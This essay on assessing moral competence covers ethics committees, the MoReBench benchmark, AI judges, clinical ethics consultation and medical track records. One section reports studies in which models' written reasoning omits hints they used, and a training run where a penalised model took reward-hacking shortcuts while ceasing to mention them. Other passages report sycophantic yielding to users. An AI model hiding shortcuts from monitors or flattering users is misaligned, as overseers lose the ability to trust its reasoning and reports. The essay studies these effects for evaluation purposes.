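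Inconsistency of this kind is common. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found 61 papers on variation between committees, and several studies in the review reported that boards applied the same guidelines differently. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (2019) described unexplained variation across Europe in approvals for a single study of critically ill patients.

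### Carelessness or moral difference

Angell's group asked whether such disparities come from differences in moral judgement, which may be acceptable or even desirable, or from carelessness and conflicts of interest, which are not. The disagreement over the feeding trial was probably moral, because both sides knew the facts and differed over what consent requires. One of the committees that refused the trial called the opt-out "recruitment without consent", while parents who had helped to design the trial considered the opt-out valid.

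A fourth committee also called the opt-out unethical at first, because it gave parents "a subtle push" towards taking part. It changed its mind when the researchers sent more evidence supporting the opt-out, so its disagreement was at least partly about facts. The herbal medicine exercise is harder to interpret, because Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused the study while others only asked for changes.

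It would help if each member recorded the facts they relied on, the consideration that decided the case for them, and what would change their mind. If two members relied on different facts, the chair can check which facts are correct and ask both to score again. The panel could also mix an old case into its workload some months later, with the names changed. A member who reverses their decision without a new reason was probably guessing the first time.

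A moral difference should remain after both checks, but so would a stable prejudice, such as distrust of inexperienced applicants. The panel can check for prejudice by comparing a member's stated reason with their other decisions. A member who rejects opt-out consent when a newcomer proposes it, but accepts the same arrangement from a professor, isn't applying a principle about consent.

If assessors' scores differ for moral reasons, averaging them is the wrong way to deal with the difference. Suppose two panel members give a decision 2 out of 10 because it violated a patient's rights, and two others give it 8 because it saved her life. The average is 5, the score for a mediocre decision, but none of the four thinks the decision was mediocre.

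### Criteria written by philosophers

Panels of experts now help to assess AI systems too. For the largest effort so far, a benchmark called *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy, about two thirds with doctorates, to write marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In 59 per cent of these, the model advises a person, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest it has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

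For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critical fault. A second expert then reviewed and edited the list. This produced 23,018 criteria in total. Only two of the 53 experts worked on each scenario, and the second had already read the first one's list, which tends to raise *r*. The range of views was also limited, since 83 per cent of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. In a summary for Scale Labs, also called *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) acknowledge that the experts were mostly Western and suggest similar studies in other cultures.

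An AI judge reads a model's reasoning and decides whether it meets each criterion. Negative criteria describe faults, and the reasoning gets credit for avoiding them. The score is in effect the credit received as a share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a scenario had four criteria, weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3. Reasoning that met only the first and avoided the fault would score 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent. A second version of the score corrects for length by multiplying the result by 1,000 and dividing it by the average number of characters in the model's answers. This halves the score of a model that averages 2,000 characters.

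Chiu and colleagues found that models from 2025 satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations. (These are the averages in their results table. Their text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, which other writers have repeated.) Larger models often did no better than smaller ones from the same developer, and skill in mathematics or coding did not predict the scores. When the researchers told models to reason within a particular moral theory, the models did best with Kantian and utilitarian ethics, at about 65 per cent, and worst with contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to, at 57 per cent.

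To check whether the criteria accommodate a range of moral views, one test used 30 scenarios for which one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side.

In June 2026, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* scored the final answers of newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72 and GPT-5.4 70. Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, also scored 72. These scores appear to be on the same scale as those for the experts' arguments, and if so, all four models outscored the philosophers. That may be only because the models wrote more, since the experts' pieces were about 500 words long and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

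Kierans and colleagues object that the correction for length rewards minimal answers that satisfy the criteria without revealing the reasoning behind them. Under the formula, a model that earned 50 per cent with answers averaging 500 characters would get a corrected score of 100. They also point out that a model can gain marks for mentioning a consideration it didn't use, or lose marks for failing to mention one it did. The checklists at ethics stations have the same weakness.

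The June 2026 paper argues that the criteria were too narrow. One criterion, for a patient who doubts their therapist's advice on medication, checked whether the answer described the bad precedent of habitually ignoring such advice, which a good answer might easily leave out. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria it checked broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. After AI models rewrote these, the average score rose from 71 to 89.

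Some of that rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The experts' instructions had also been hard to satisfy together, since each criterion had to be specific to the dilemma as well. Still, the rewriting shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the experts phrased their criteria. It also brought all 13 models' scores to between 84 and 92, with the small Qwen model level with GPT-5.4, so the revised test is little help in telling which models reason better.

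### AI models as judges

Having philosophers mark every answer against every criterion would be too expensive, so MoReBench uses an AI judge. It tested several judges against human markers on 7,176 decisions and chose one that scored 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly credited criteria. The most accurate judge scored 77 but cost about eighty times as much. Two human experts marking the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.75, far above the figure for the English ethics committees, though deciding whether an answer mentions something is easier than deciding whether a study is ethical.

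Many evaluators use several AI judges in the hope that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far they do. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

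The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average. By the formula above, a panel of nine judges leaves 0.391 + 0.609/9 = 0.459 of a single judge's error variance. Since *n* independent judges would leave 1/*n*, the panel is equivalent to 1/0.459, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding similar models could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for people was 5.8.

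Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of items, the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

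Panels can still be useful despite these results. Kohli could identify the best judge only because there was an answer key, and in ethics there usually isn't one. A panel at least protects the evaluator from relying on the worst judge alone. The tasks were also not moral ones. Where people are divided, a model that disagrees with the majority may not be wrong.

On moral questions, models seem to differ more. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes in which people had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87 per cent. Agreement between the models was low, but their combined verdicts came close to the human consensus. Combining verdicts can cancel out opposite leanings but not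 shared errors, and all seven models might still have overlooked the same fact.

AI judges may also share a preference for text written by AI. In the June 2026 study, three models judged whether criteria written by human experts and by 14 AI models were general enough. All three ranked the human criteria last, passing 60 per cent of them on average, compared with 81 per cent of the AI criteria. Only GPT-5.4 ranked its own criteria first, and the other two judges also rated those highly, so simple favouritism towards their own output doesn't explain the result. The human criteria may have been narrower, or the judges may have preferred a style that AI models have in common. Philosophers could settle the question by judging the same criteria without knowing who wrote them. If the preference is real, adding AI judges from other developers won't remove it.

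Similar doubts apply to some published benchmarks. *MORU*, a test of moral compassion, averages the marks of two AI judges, one of them GPT-5-nano, and the two top scorers were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini. They may deserve their places, and one could check by seeing whether the other judge, a Gemini model, also ranks them first. Philosophy Bench, another 2026 benchmark, takes a majority vote of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals*, Opus 4.7 was also one of the models tested. It carried out only 24 per cent of requests that would break a duty-based moral principle, so one of the three judges has strong moral leanings.

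### What a panel for AI systems would need

The first requirement is that members record their scores before seeing each other's or the AI judge's. A person who starts from an AI judge's verdict is like the second expert on each MoReBench scenario, who started from someone else's list. The panel can also use these first scores to estimate *r*.

AI judges can still do most of the marking, but people should mark a random sample of the answers on which the AI judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Sending people only the disagreements would save money, but it would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes in Kohli's test.

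A panel's members should come from several moral traditions, and somebody other than the developer should choose them. For a model with users in Lagos and Oslo, a panel of philosophers trained in three English-speaking countries is too narrow, however carefully they mark. A wider panel will agree less, so its organisers should check whether low agreement comes from carelessness before treating it as a fault. The panel can still enforce a minimum standard, because that requires agreement only about clear failures.

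The panel should also publish its dissents. If the only published result of the feeding trial's review had been that most committees approved it, nobody would have known that the objection was to the opt-out, or that a signed consent form might have resolved it. A report on an AI system could state that seven members would allow its use in hospices and two would not, because it steers families towards ending treatment. A hospice that shares the minority's concern could then decline to use the system or ask the developer to change it. The report can leave out the dissenters' names if they might face pressure, but it should give their reasons in their own words.

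## Case discussion and the work of ethics committees

In case discussion, the assessor replies to the candidate's answers, whereas most panels only mark them. The candidate has to find the facts of a case, propose what to do, answer objections, and change the proposal if an objection is good. The assessor often learns more from the later answers than from the first.

Senior doctors assess junior ones by discussing cases on ward rounds. In ethics, the most developed form of case discussion is consultation by a hospital ethics committee or a consultant working for one. Its purpose is to help with the case, and it tests the consultant only as a by-product.

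### From request to recommendation

Suppose Robert, who is 71, has been on a ventilator for three weeks, since a severe stroke. The intensive care doctors believe they are only prolonging his death. His daughter Ruth, whom he legally appointed to make his medical decisions, wants them to continue. His son Daniel thinks he would have hated this.

A night nurse suggests calling the ethics service, and the doctor in charge writes the request in Robert's chart. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation* advises consultants to find out who is really asking and to speak to that person at the start, because the idea often comes from a nurse, social worker or chaplain. The doctor hopes the consultant will persuade Ruth to let go, while the nurse worries that nobody has told Ruth how often Robert seems to be in pain.

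The consultant reads the record and talks to everyone separately. She learns that the family has heard two different prognoses. The intensive care doctor told them that Robert would never wake, but the neurologist thinks it is too early to know, because sedatives affected the results of the last examination. Daniel tells her that Robert once visited a friend in a nursing home and said afterwards that nobody should ever keep him alive like that. Ruth remembers the remark too, but the friend had advanced dementia, and she doubts her father meant it to apply to any other condition. The dispute is partly about medical facts and partly about what Robert meant.

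When the consultant brings everyone together, she is inclined to recommend stopping. Ruth objects that her father was talking about an irreversible condition, and nobody has yet shown that his is irreversible. The neurologist's doubts make this a good objection, and the consultant changes her mind. The intensive care doctor then objects that waiting will make Robert suffer. The consultant thinks this justifies better pain relief and a time limit, but not stopping now.

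She writes in the chart that the team should continue ventilation for ten days, reduce the sedatives if that is safe, repeat the neurological examination and meet the family again on a fixed date. If the neurologist then expects no return of awareness, Ruth should decide as her father would have, and the team should be ready to withdraw the ventilator and keep him comfortable.

Some services would have held the same meeting without making a recommendation. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) examines more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital where recommendations are optional. The consultant there mainly helps the parties reach their own decision. An assessor could still judge how she ran the meeting, but would see less of her own moral judgement.

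### Who is competent to advise

In *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* (second edition, 2011), the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities says that consultants need skill in analysing moral problems, skill in running a consultation and dealing with people, and knowledge of areas such as ethics, law and hospital policy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, turned similar skills into a form. Its *Ethics Consultation Service Proficiency Assessment Tool* (2011) grades consultants as novice, basic or advanced at tasks such as identifying the conflict of values behind a request and who should make the decision. In Robert's case, a consultant who overlooked Ruth's legal authority would do badly at identifying the decision-maker. Someone with no view on whether to continue ventilation can assess these skills, as with Rawls's marks of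 a competent judge.

The society's certificate, the HEC-C (Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified), dates from 2018. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and then take a multiple-choice exam. In *Problems and Prospects*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes compare it to the American medical licensing exams, because both test minimal knowledge and neither correlates strongly with expertise. A consultant who knows all the relevant law might still not ask the neurologist about the sedatives.

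The society had earlier tried portfolios, in which consultants submit evidence of their work, including write-ups of real cases. In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues found the method feasible, and the 23 portfolios received a reasonably wide range of scores. Reviewers need that spread to tell consultants apart, but it doesn't show that the high scorers give better advice. Consultants may also choose cases that went well. The original plan was to follow the portfolio with an oral examination, a case discussion in the sense used here, but the certificate has no such stage.

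Another approach is to score the consultation itself. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues developed the *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, with which trained raters judge a consultation from its written record. The raters look at four elements and then give the whole record a single rating, placing it at one of four levels of quality. Robert's record might contain entries like these:

| Element | A useful entry | A weak entry |
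| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics question | Should the team continue ventilation when Ruth, who has authority to decide, wants it and the doctors expect no benefit? | Family in denial |
| Information about this case | The doctors disagree about recovery, and sedatives affected the last examination. Ruth and Daniel interpret Robert's remark differently. | Severe stroke, poor outlook |
| Ethical analysis | Why the remark may not apply to a condition that could improve, and why Robert's pain still matters | Autonomy conflicts with beneficence |
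| Conclusions or recommendations | Continue for ten days, examine again, meet on a fixed date | Keep talking to the family |

Veterans Affairs has plenty of ethics consultation records to score. Its database, in use since 2008, holds more than 18,000 consultations, according to Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*. But a rater sees only what the consultant wrote down, and the record might look just as complete if the consultant had never spoken to a worried nurse. This weakness would be worse with an AI system, because a language model can write a thorough-looking record far more easily than it can find out that a nurse is worried.

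### What consultations achieve

Two national surveys show how little practice most American ethics consultants get. *Ethics Consultation in United States Hospitals* (Fox, Myers and Pearlman, 2007) found that 81 per cent of general hospitals had a consultation service, but the median service had handled three cases in the previous year. Only about 5 per cent of consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. When Fox, Danis and colleagues (2022) repeated the survey in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, they estimated that the national total had almost doubled, to 68,000 consultations a year, but the median was still three. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28 to 19 per cent.

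Three cases a year are too few to judge anyone's performance. If performance in one consultation predicts performance in the next as poorly as one ethics station predicts another in a medical examination, a hospital might need more than a decade of cases to assess its ethics service reliably.

*Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known trial of ethics consultation. The trial enrolled 551 intensive care patients in seven American hospitals after conflicts over values arose about their treatment. The researchers offered a consultation in about half the cases, chosen at random. Patients in the two groups died at similar rates. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of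 the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives involved in consultations, 87 per cent found them helpful.

This is good evidence that consultations change what happens. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the extra days were worth having, and families and clinical teams often disagree about that. The similar death rates count against the most worrying explanation, that consultants talked families into giving up on patients who would have survived. But consultants who pressed every family to accept death a few days earlier could also have produced these results. The trial tested the offer of a service, so it can't show which consultants were good at the work.

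Ethics consultants may also disagree with each other. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking surveyed consultants about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. The consultants often gave different recommendations about life-prolonging treatment for the same case. Research ethics committees are similarly inconsistent in their judgments of proposed studies.

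Watson and Guidry-Grimes think that critics exaggerate such disagreement. The four ethicists in their department hold different views about moral theory, yet agree in the vast majority of their consultations on what matters and what to recommend. This testimony is useful, but colleagues who discuss cases every week tend to converge, and they may share mistakes. Their agreement is also compatible with the 1993 survey, since most consultations are probably easier than the cases Fox and Stocking chose.

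### Advice without feedback

A surgeon who nicks an artery finds out at once. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls surgery a "kind" learning environment, because feedback comes quickly and depends closely on skill. In a "wicked" learning environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Watson and Guidry-Grimes argue that ethics consultants work in a wicked one, partly because they have to advise on the aims of treatment, which are also the standard for measuring success.

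If the team withdraws Robert's ventilator and he dies, nobody will learn whether he would have woken. If he survives for years without speaking, Ruth may be grateful and Daniel appalled. In either case, the consultant could repeat the same mistake for her whole career while growing more confident. This problem is more practical than the credentials problem because it affects how people become competent as well as how others recognise their competence.

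Watson and Guidry-Grimes warn against the usual substitutes, such as shorter hospital stays, which can mislead, and satisfaction surveys, which may reach only the people who liked the advice. They want regular feedback from well-placed people on the full range of a consultant's skills, and they believe that methods from other wicked environments can help. One such method is to record forecasts. Before the second meeting, Robert's consultant could write down how likely she thinks it is that he will show awareness and that Ruth will accept the neurologist's conclusion, then check both forecasts against what happens. A second consultant could also read the record with the recommendation removed, write her own, and compare the two. None of this would prove that ten more days was the right advice, but it would expose poor judgement about facts and people, which probably causes a good deal of bad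 advice.

### Discussing a case with an AI system

Discussion can reveal things about an AI system that a fixed set of questions misses. An assessor could give a model only the doctor's request about Robert and let it ask for more information, with answers prepared in a file. The assessor would then see whether the model asks who has authority to decide, or asks whether anything affected the last neurological examination. Snoswell and colleagues found that very few published tests check whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

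The assessor can also change a fact halfway through. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reported on a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai and elsewhere altered well-known ethics cases. The models sometimes missed the change and usually gave the familiar answer. In one altered case, the parents had already agreed to a blood transfusion for their child, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. In a discussion, the assessor could ask such a model what the parents had decided. Repeating that they had refused would be a more serious fault than a careless error that the model corrected when asked.

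Many studies of AI in medical ethics involve no discussion. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, from October 2026, gave five models 60 new dilemmas with a fixed prompt and used their yes-or-no answers as the main result. The researchers ran each case three times with the randomness setting at zero. This method is sensible for comparing which actions models approve, but it can't show how well a model's answer would hold up under questioning.

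In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) offer a useful plan for such questioning by dividing moral advice into steps. The adviser lists the available actions and the likely consequences of each, turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, and checks the consequences against that precept. For Robert, "respect his wishes" might become "don't keep him alive if he will never be aware again". An assessor can challenge each step separately and see whether a bad recommendation came from a missed option, a wrong forecast or a crude reading of the value. Performance varied considerably among the openly available models they tested, which were weakest at abductive reasoning, or inferring what best fits the evidence.

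### Revising and yielding

Robert's consultant changed her mind because Ruth had found a gap in her argument. Another consultant might have changed his mind because Ruth was crying and he wanted the meeting to end, and he would have written the same recommendation. Revising a judgement means changing it in response to a fact or argument that bears on the question, whereas yielding means changing it because someone insists.

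Language models have a reputation for yielding to users. In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented models with moral conflicts between two people, told from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since each party leaves things out, but a careful adviser would notice the omissions more often.

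Models can also follow bad advice when they have a task to complete. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind added plausible but wrong suggestions to a test of computer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent, and warning it to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. These were technical tasks with checkable answers. On moral questions, a model might resist bad advice more because developers have trained it to be careful, or less because no failed test would show that the advice was wrong.

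A short test could separate revising from yielding. The assessor gives the model a case, obtains a recommendation, and then continues the same conversation in four different ways, starting each time from that recommendation. If the model has recommended ten more days for Robert, the continuations might be:

| Continuation | What the user adds | What a good adviser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New fact | Daniel has found a signed statement in which Robert refuses ventilation beyond two weeks, whatever his chances | Changes the recommendation, or explains why the statement might not be valid |
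| Pressure | A hospital manager repeats three times that the advice is wrong and disappointing | Keeps it |
| Bad argument | A fluent paragraph invokes a famous professor and the price of the ventilator's spare parts | Keeps it and explains the flaw |
| Repetition | The user asks for the recommendation again | Keeps it |

The last continuation shows how often the model changes its answer at random. The main result is the gap between how often it changes its answer after a new fact and how often it does so after pressure or a bad argument. Suppose Model A changes its answer in 80 per cent of runs after a new fact and 70 per cent after pressure, Model B in 75 and 10 per cent, and Model C in 12 and 8 per cent. Model A usually changes its answer in both cases, and Model C rarely does in either. Only Model B, with a gap of 65 percentage points, usually changes its answer after a new fact but rarely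 after pressure. An assessor who measured only resistance to pressure would rank Model C above Model B.

The messages should be about equally long and polite, or the model may respond to tone. In half the cases the new fact should favour continuing treatment, so that a model that generally leans towards withdrawal gains no advantage. People with different moral views should agree beforehand that each new fact is relevant. The pressure should also come from someone whose feelings don't bear on the decision. Ruth's distress is partly a reason, because she will have to live with the outcome, but the manager's disappointment isn't.

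Running each continuation of forty cases ten times would take 1,600 short conversations. A computer could run them in an afternoon, but that is far more than anyone could ask a hospital consultant to do.

### Why persuasive reasons are weak evidence

An assessor may be tempted to skip all this and just read the model's reasons, which people tend to find convincing. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adapted Alan Turing's idea that a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the researchers had chosen the other as the best of 68 students' answers.

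At first the participants didn't know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not as more compassionate. The preference was consistent but modest, and on the overall measure the typical participant favoured GPT-4 over the student by a net 1.4 passages in ten. Once the participants knew that each pair included a computer's answer, 80 per cent of them identified it more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as human, possibly because its answers seemed better to the participants.

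*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding comparison than students. It tested a later model, GPT-4o, against the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, though perhaps they just liked its style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot designed to reduce the influence of style. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and asked people with experience of ethical decisions to compare the two on twenty dilemmas from the column. They concluded that models can give high-quality advice to people with this experience too.

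Professional ethicists have also been fairly positive. In the early study *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, six of them rated GPT-4's answers to eight medical cases 4.1 out of 5 on average. The answers scored highest on clarity, the quality least useful for telling good advice from well-written bad advice.

All four studies measured *perceived* moral expertise. They show that GPT-4 and its successor could write moral advice that people respect, but they are much weaker evidence of competence, because incompetent candidates may also give persuasive reasons. Suppose half of all candidates are competent and 95 per cent of those give persuasive reasons. If only 30 per cent of incompetent candidates do, then hearing persuasive reasons raises the probability of competence from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. If 90 per cent of incompetent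 candidates do, the probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. These percentages are invented, but medical students are probably closer to the first case and language models to the second, because models can write fluently about almost anything, including the opposite conclusion, and developers train them partly on which answers people prefer.

None of the four studies let the judges argue back either. Aharoni and colleagues list this among their limitations. A participant who doubted GPT-4's account of the robbery couldn't raise an objection and see whether the argument held up.

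### Stated reasons and real ones

A candidate may give a good reason and defend it well even though something else led to the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer showed that it had used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

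Training can make the mismatch worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

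Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and had nothing to do with medical ethics. Still, a developer who penalised callous-sounding reasoning about patients could similarly end up with a model that never mentions the cost of Robert's bed but still takes it into account.

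People also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. The federal judges who treated a remorseful general more leniently never mentioned his remorse. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people for their opinions on moral questions, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. They seem to have assumed that the opinion on the page was theirs and looked for reasons to support it.

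It would therefore be unfair to expect a model to have self-knowledge that few people have. But human institutions can partly make up for this lack, because colleagues remember what someone said before. If Robert's consultant writes that his wishes should decide the matter, the intensive care doctor can quote this back to her a month later, when another patient's wishes are inconvenient. A model may have no record of what it told the last family, and nobody at the bedside may have seen that conversation.

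An assessor can compare a model's answers across conversations that the model doesn't remember. If the model gives uncertain recovery as its reason for recommending ten more days, the assessor starts a new conversation in which recovery is impossible and sees whether the recommendation changes. In another, the assessor adds that the unit is short of beds. If the model now recommends stopping and doesn't mention the beds, its stated reason wasn't the whole reason. Nobody can run this test cleanly on a human consultant, who would remember the earlier version.

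How much a mismatch matters depends on how the reasons will be used. Galatolo and colleagues point out that whether the reasoning behind moral advice is valid doesn't depend on its source. If a model tells Ruth that her father's remark may not apply to a condition that could improve, she can judge the point on its merits, as she would if she had read it in a book. But a hospital deciding whether to let the model advise the next hundred families needs to know what actually determines its recommendations. It should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, and give that reasoning less weight if it did.

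## Track records

An assessor who can't rely on a candidate's stated reasons can look at what the candidate has done. A track record is observed conduct in the same work, or in training for it, under ordinary conditions. Most of the evidence in a bar applicant's file comes from outside legal work, so it is not a track record in this sense. An examination result is not one either.

Suppose a hospital needs a pharmacist to look after its morphine. Helen did this job elsewhere for ten years, and her record shows no missing morphine. If the hospital hires her because of that record, it assumes that she is the person who did the earlier job, that the new job will resemble the old one, that somebody would have noticed missing morphine, and that she wasn't honest only because an auditor was watching.

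Employers can so safely assume that a person's track record is their own that they check little more than identity papers. It is much riskier to assume that somebody would have noticed any wrongdoing. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed an estimated 250 patients before a court convicted him of 15 murders. His record looked acceptable for years because the deaths of elderly patients seemed natural.

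### Medical students who later got into trouble

The best-known study of track records in medicine, *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005), looked back at how disciplined doctors had behaved in medical school. It compared 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 controls who had graduated from the same schools in roughly the same years and had no disciplinary record.

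Research assistants copied out the critical remarks about professional behaviour in each student file, from the admission interview to the dean's final letter, without knowing which doctors had been disciplined. At least two investigators then rated how serious the remarks were. Isolated mild criticism did not count. The files showed unprofessional behaviour by 92 of the disciplined doctors (39 per cent) and 90 of the controls (19 per cent).

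The usual summary of this result is an odds ratio. Among the disciplined doctors, 92 had warning signs and 143 did not, which gives odds of 0.64. Among the controls, the odds were 90 to 379, or 0.24. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.7, and it rose to 3.0 when the researchers adjusted for specialty, sex, test scores and failed courses, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 4.8. UCSF's announcement, *Disciplined Physicians Showed Warning Signs in Medical School* (2005), described disciplined doctors as three times more likely to have behaved unprofessionally as students. That figure is the ratio of the odds; the proportion with warning signs was only about twice as high among disciplined doctors as among controls.

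The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinics or failing to follow up on a patient's care. Twenty of the disciplined doctors and four of the controls had shown it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 8.5. Because these numbers are small, the plausible range is wide, from 1.8 to 40.1. Severe resistance to improvement, which included arguing with criticism, had an odds ratio of 3.1. Poor grades in the first two years and low admission test scores also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

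These failings are undramatic, and a teacher can record them without any view on moral theory. But 61 per cent of the doctors who later got into trouble had no record of unprofessional behaviour as students.

### How risky a student with warning signs is

A medical school wants to know how many students with warning signs will later misbehave. The 2005 study instead found how many disciplined doctors had shown warning signs as students. In *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, LeBlanc (2007) called confusing the two "converting a conditional", the fallacy of inferring "if B then A" from "if A then B".

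If the controls were typical of other graduates, the study suggests that students with warning signs are roughly three times as likely to face discipline. LeBlanc also objected to this inference, but that part of the objection goes too far. An odds ratio has the same value in both directions, because (92/143) ÷ (90/379) equals (92/90) ÷ (143/379). It is also close to the ratio of the risks when the outcome is rare.

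The study can't measure how likely a graduate with warning signs is to be disciplined later. Of the 182 people in the study with warning signs, 92 were later disciplined, but that share is so high only because the study included two controls for each disciplined doctor. Among all graduates with warning signs, the share would be far smaller.

A summary on a US government patient safety site made a related mistake. Papadakis and colleagues had estimated that 26 per cent of disciplinary action was attributable to unprofessional behaviour in medical school. This is the share that would disappear if students with warning signs became no riskier than the rest. The summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Disciplinary action by medical boards and prior behavior in medical schools* (2011), took it to mean that nearly a quarter of disciplined doctors "can be predicted in medical school". But a school reading the files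 would not know which of its many students with critical remarks would later be disciplined.

Three other studies make it possible to estimate the risk. *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis, Hodgson and colleagues, 2004), the pilot for the 2005 paper, compared 68 disciplined graduates of one school with 196 controls. The other two studies followed doctors from training into practice. *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training* (Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) tracked 66,171 American specialists whose supervisors had rated their professionalism. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) linked the final-year ratings of 9,340 doctors to patients' complaints in their first year of practice.

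| Study | Warning sign | Later trouble | Risk with the sign | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papadakis and colleagues (2004) | Critical remarks in the student file | Discipline by California's board | About 2.2% | About 0.8% |
| Papadakis and colleagues (2008) | Low professionalism rating during specialist training | Discipline by a state board | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Lowest group for professionalism or communication | High score for patient complaints | 4.7% | 3.3% |

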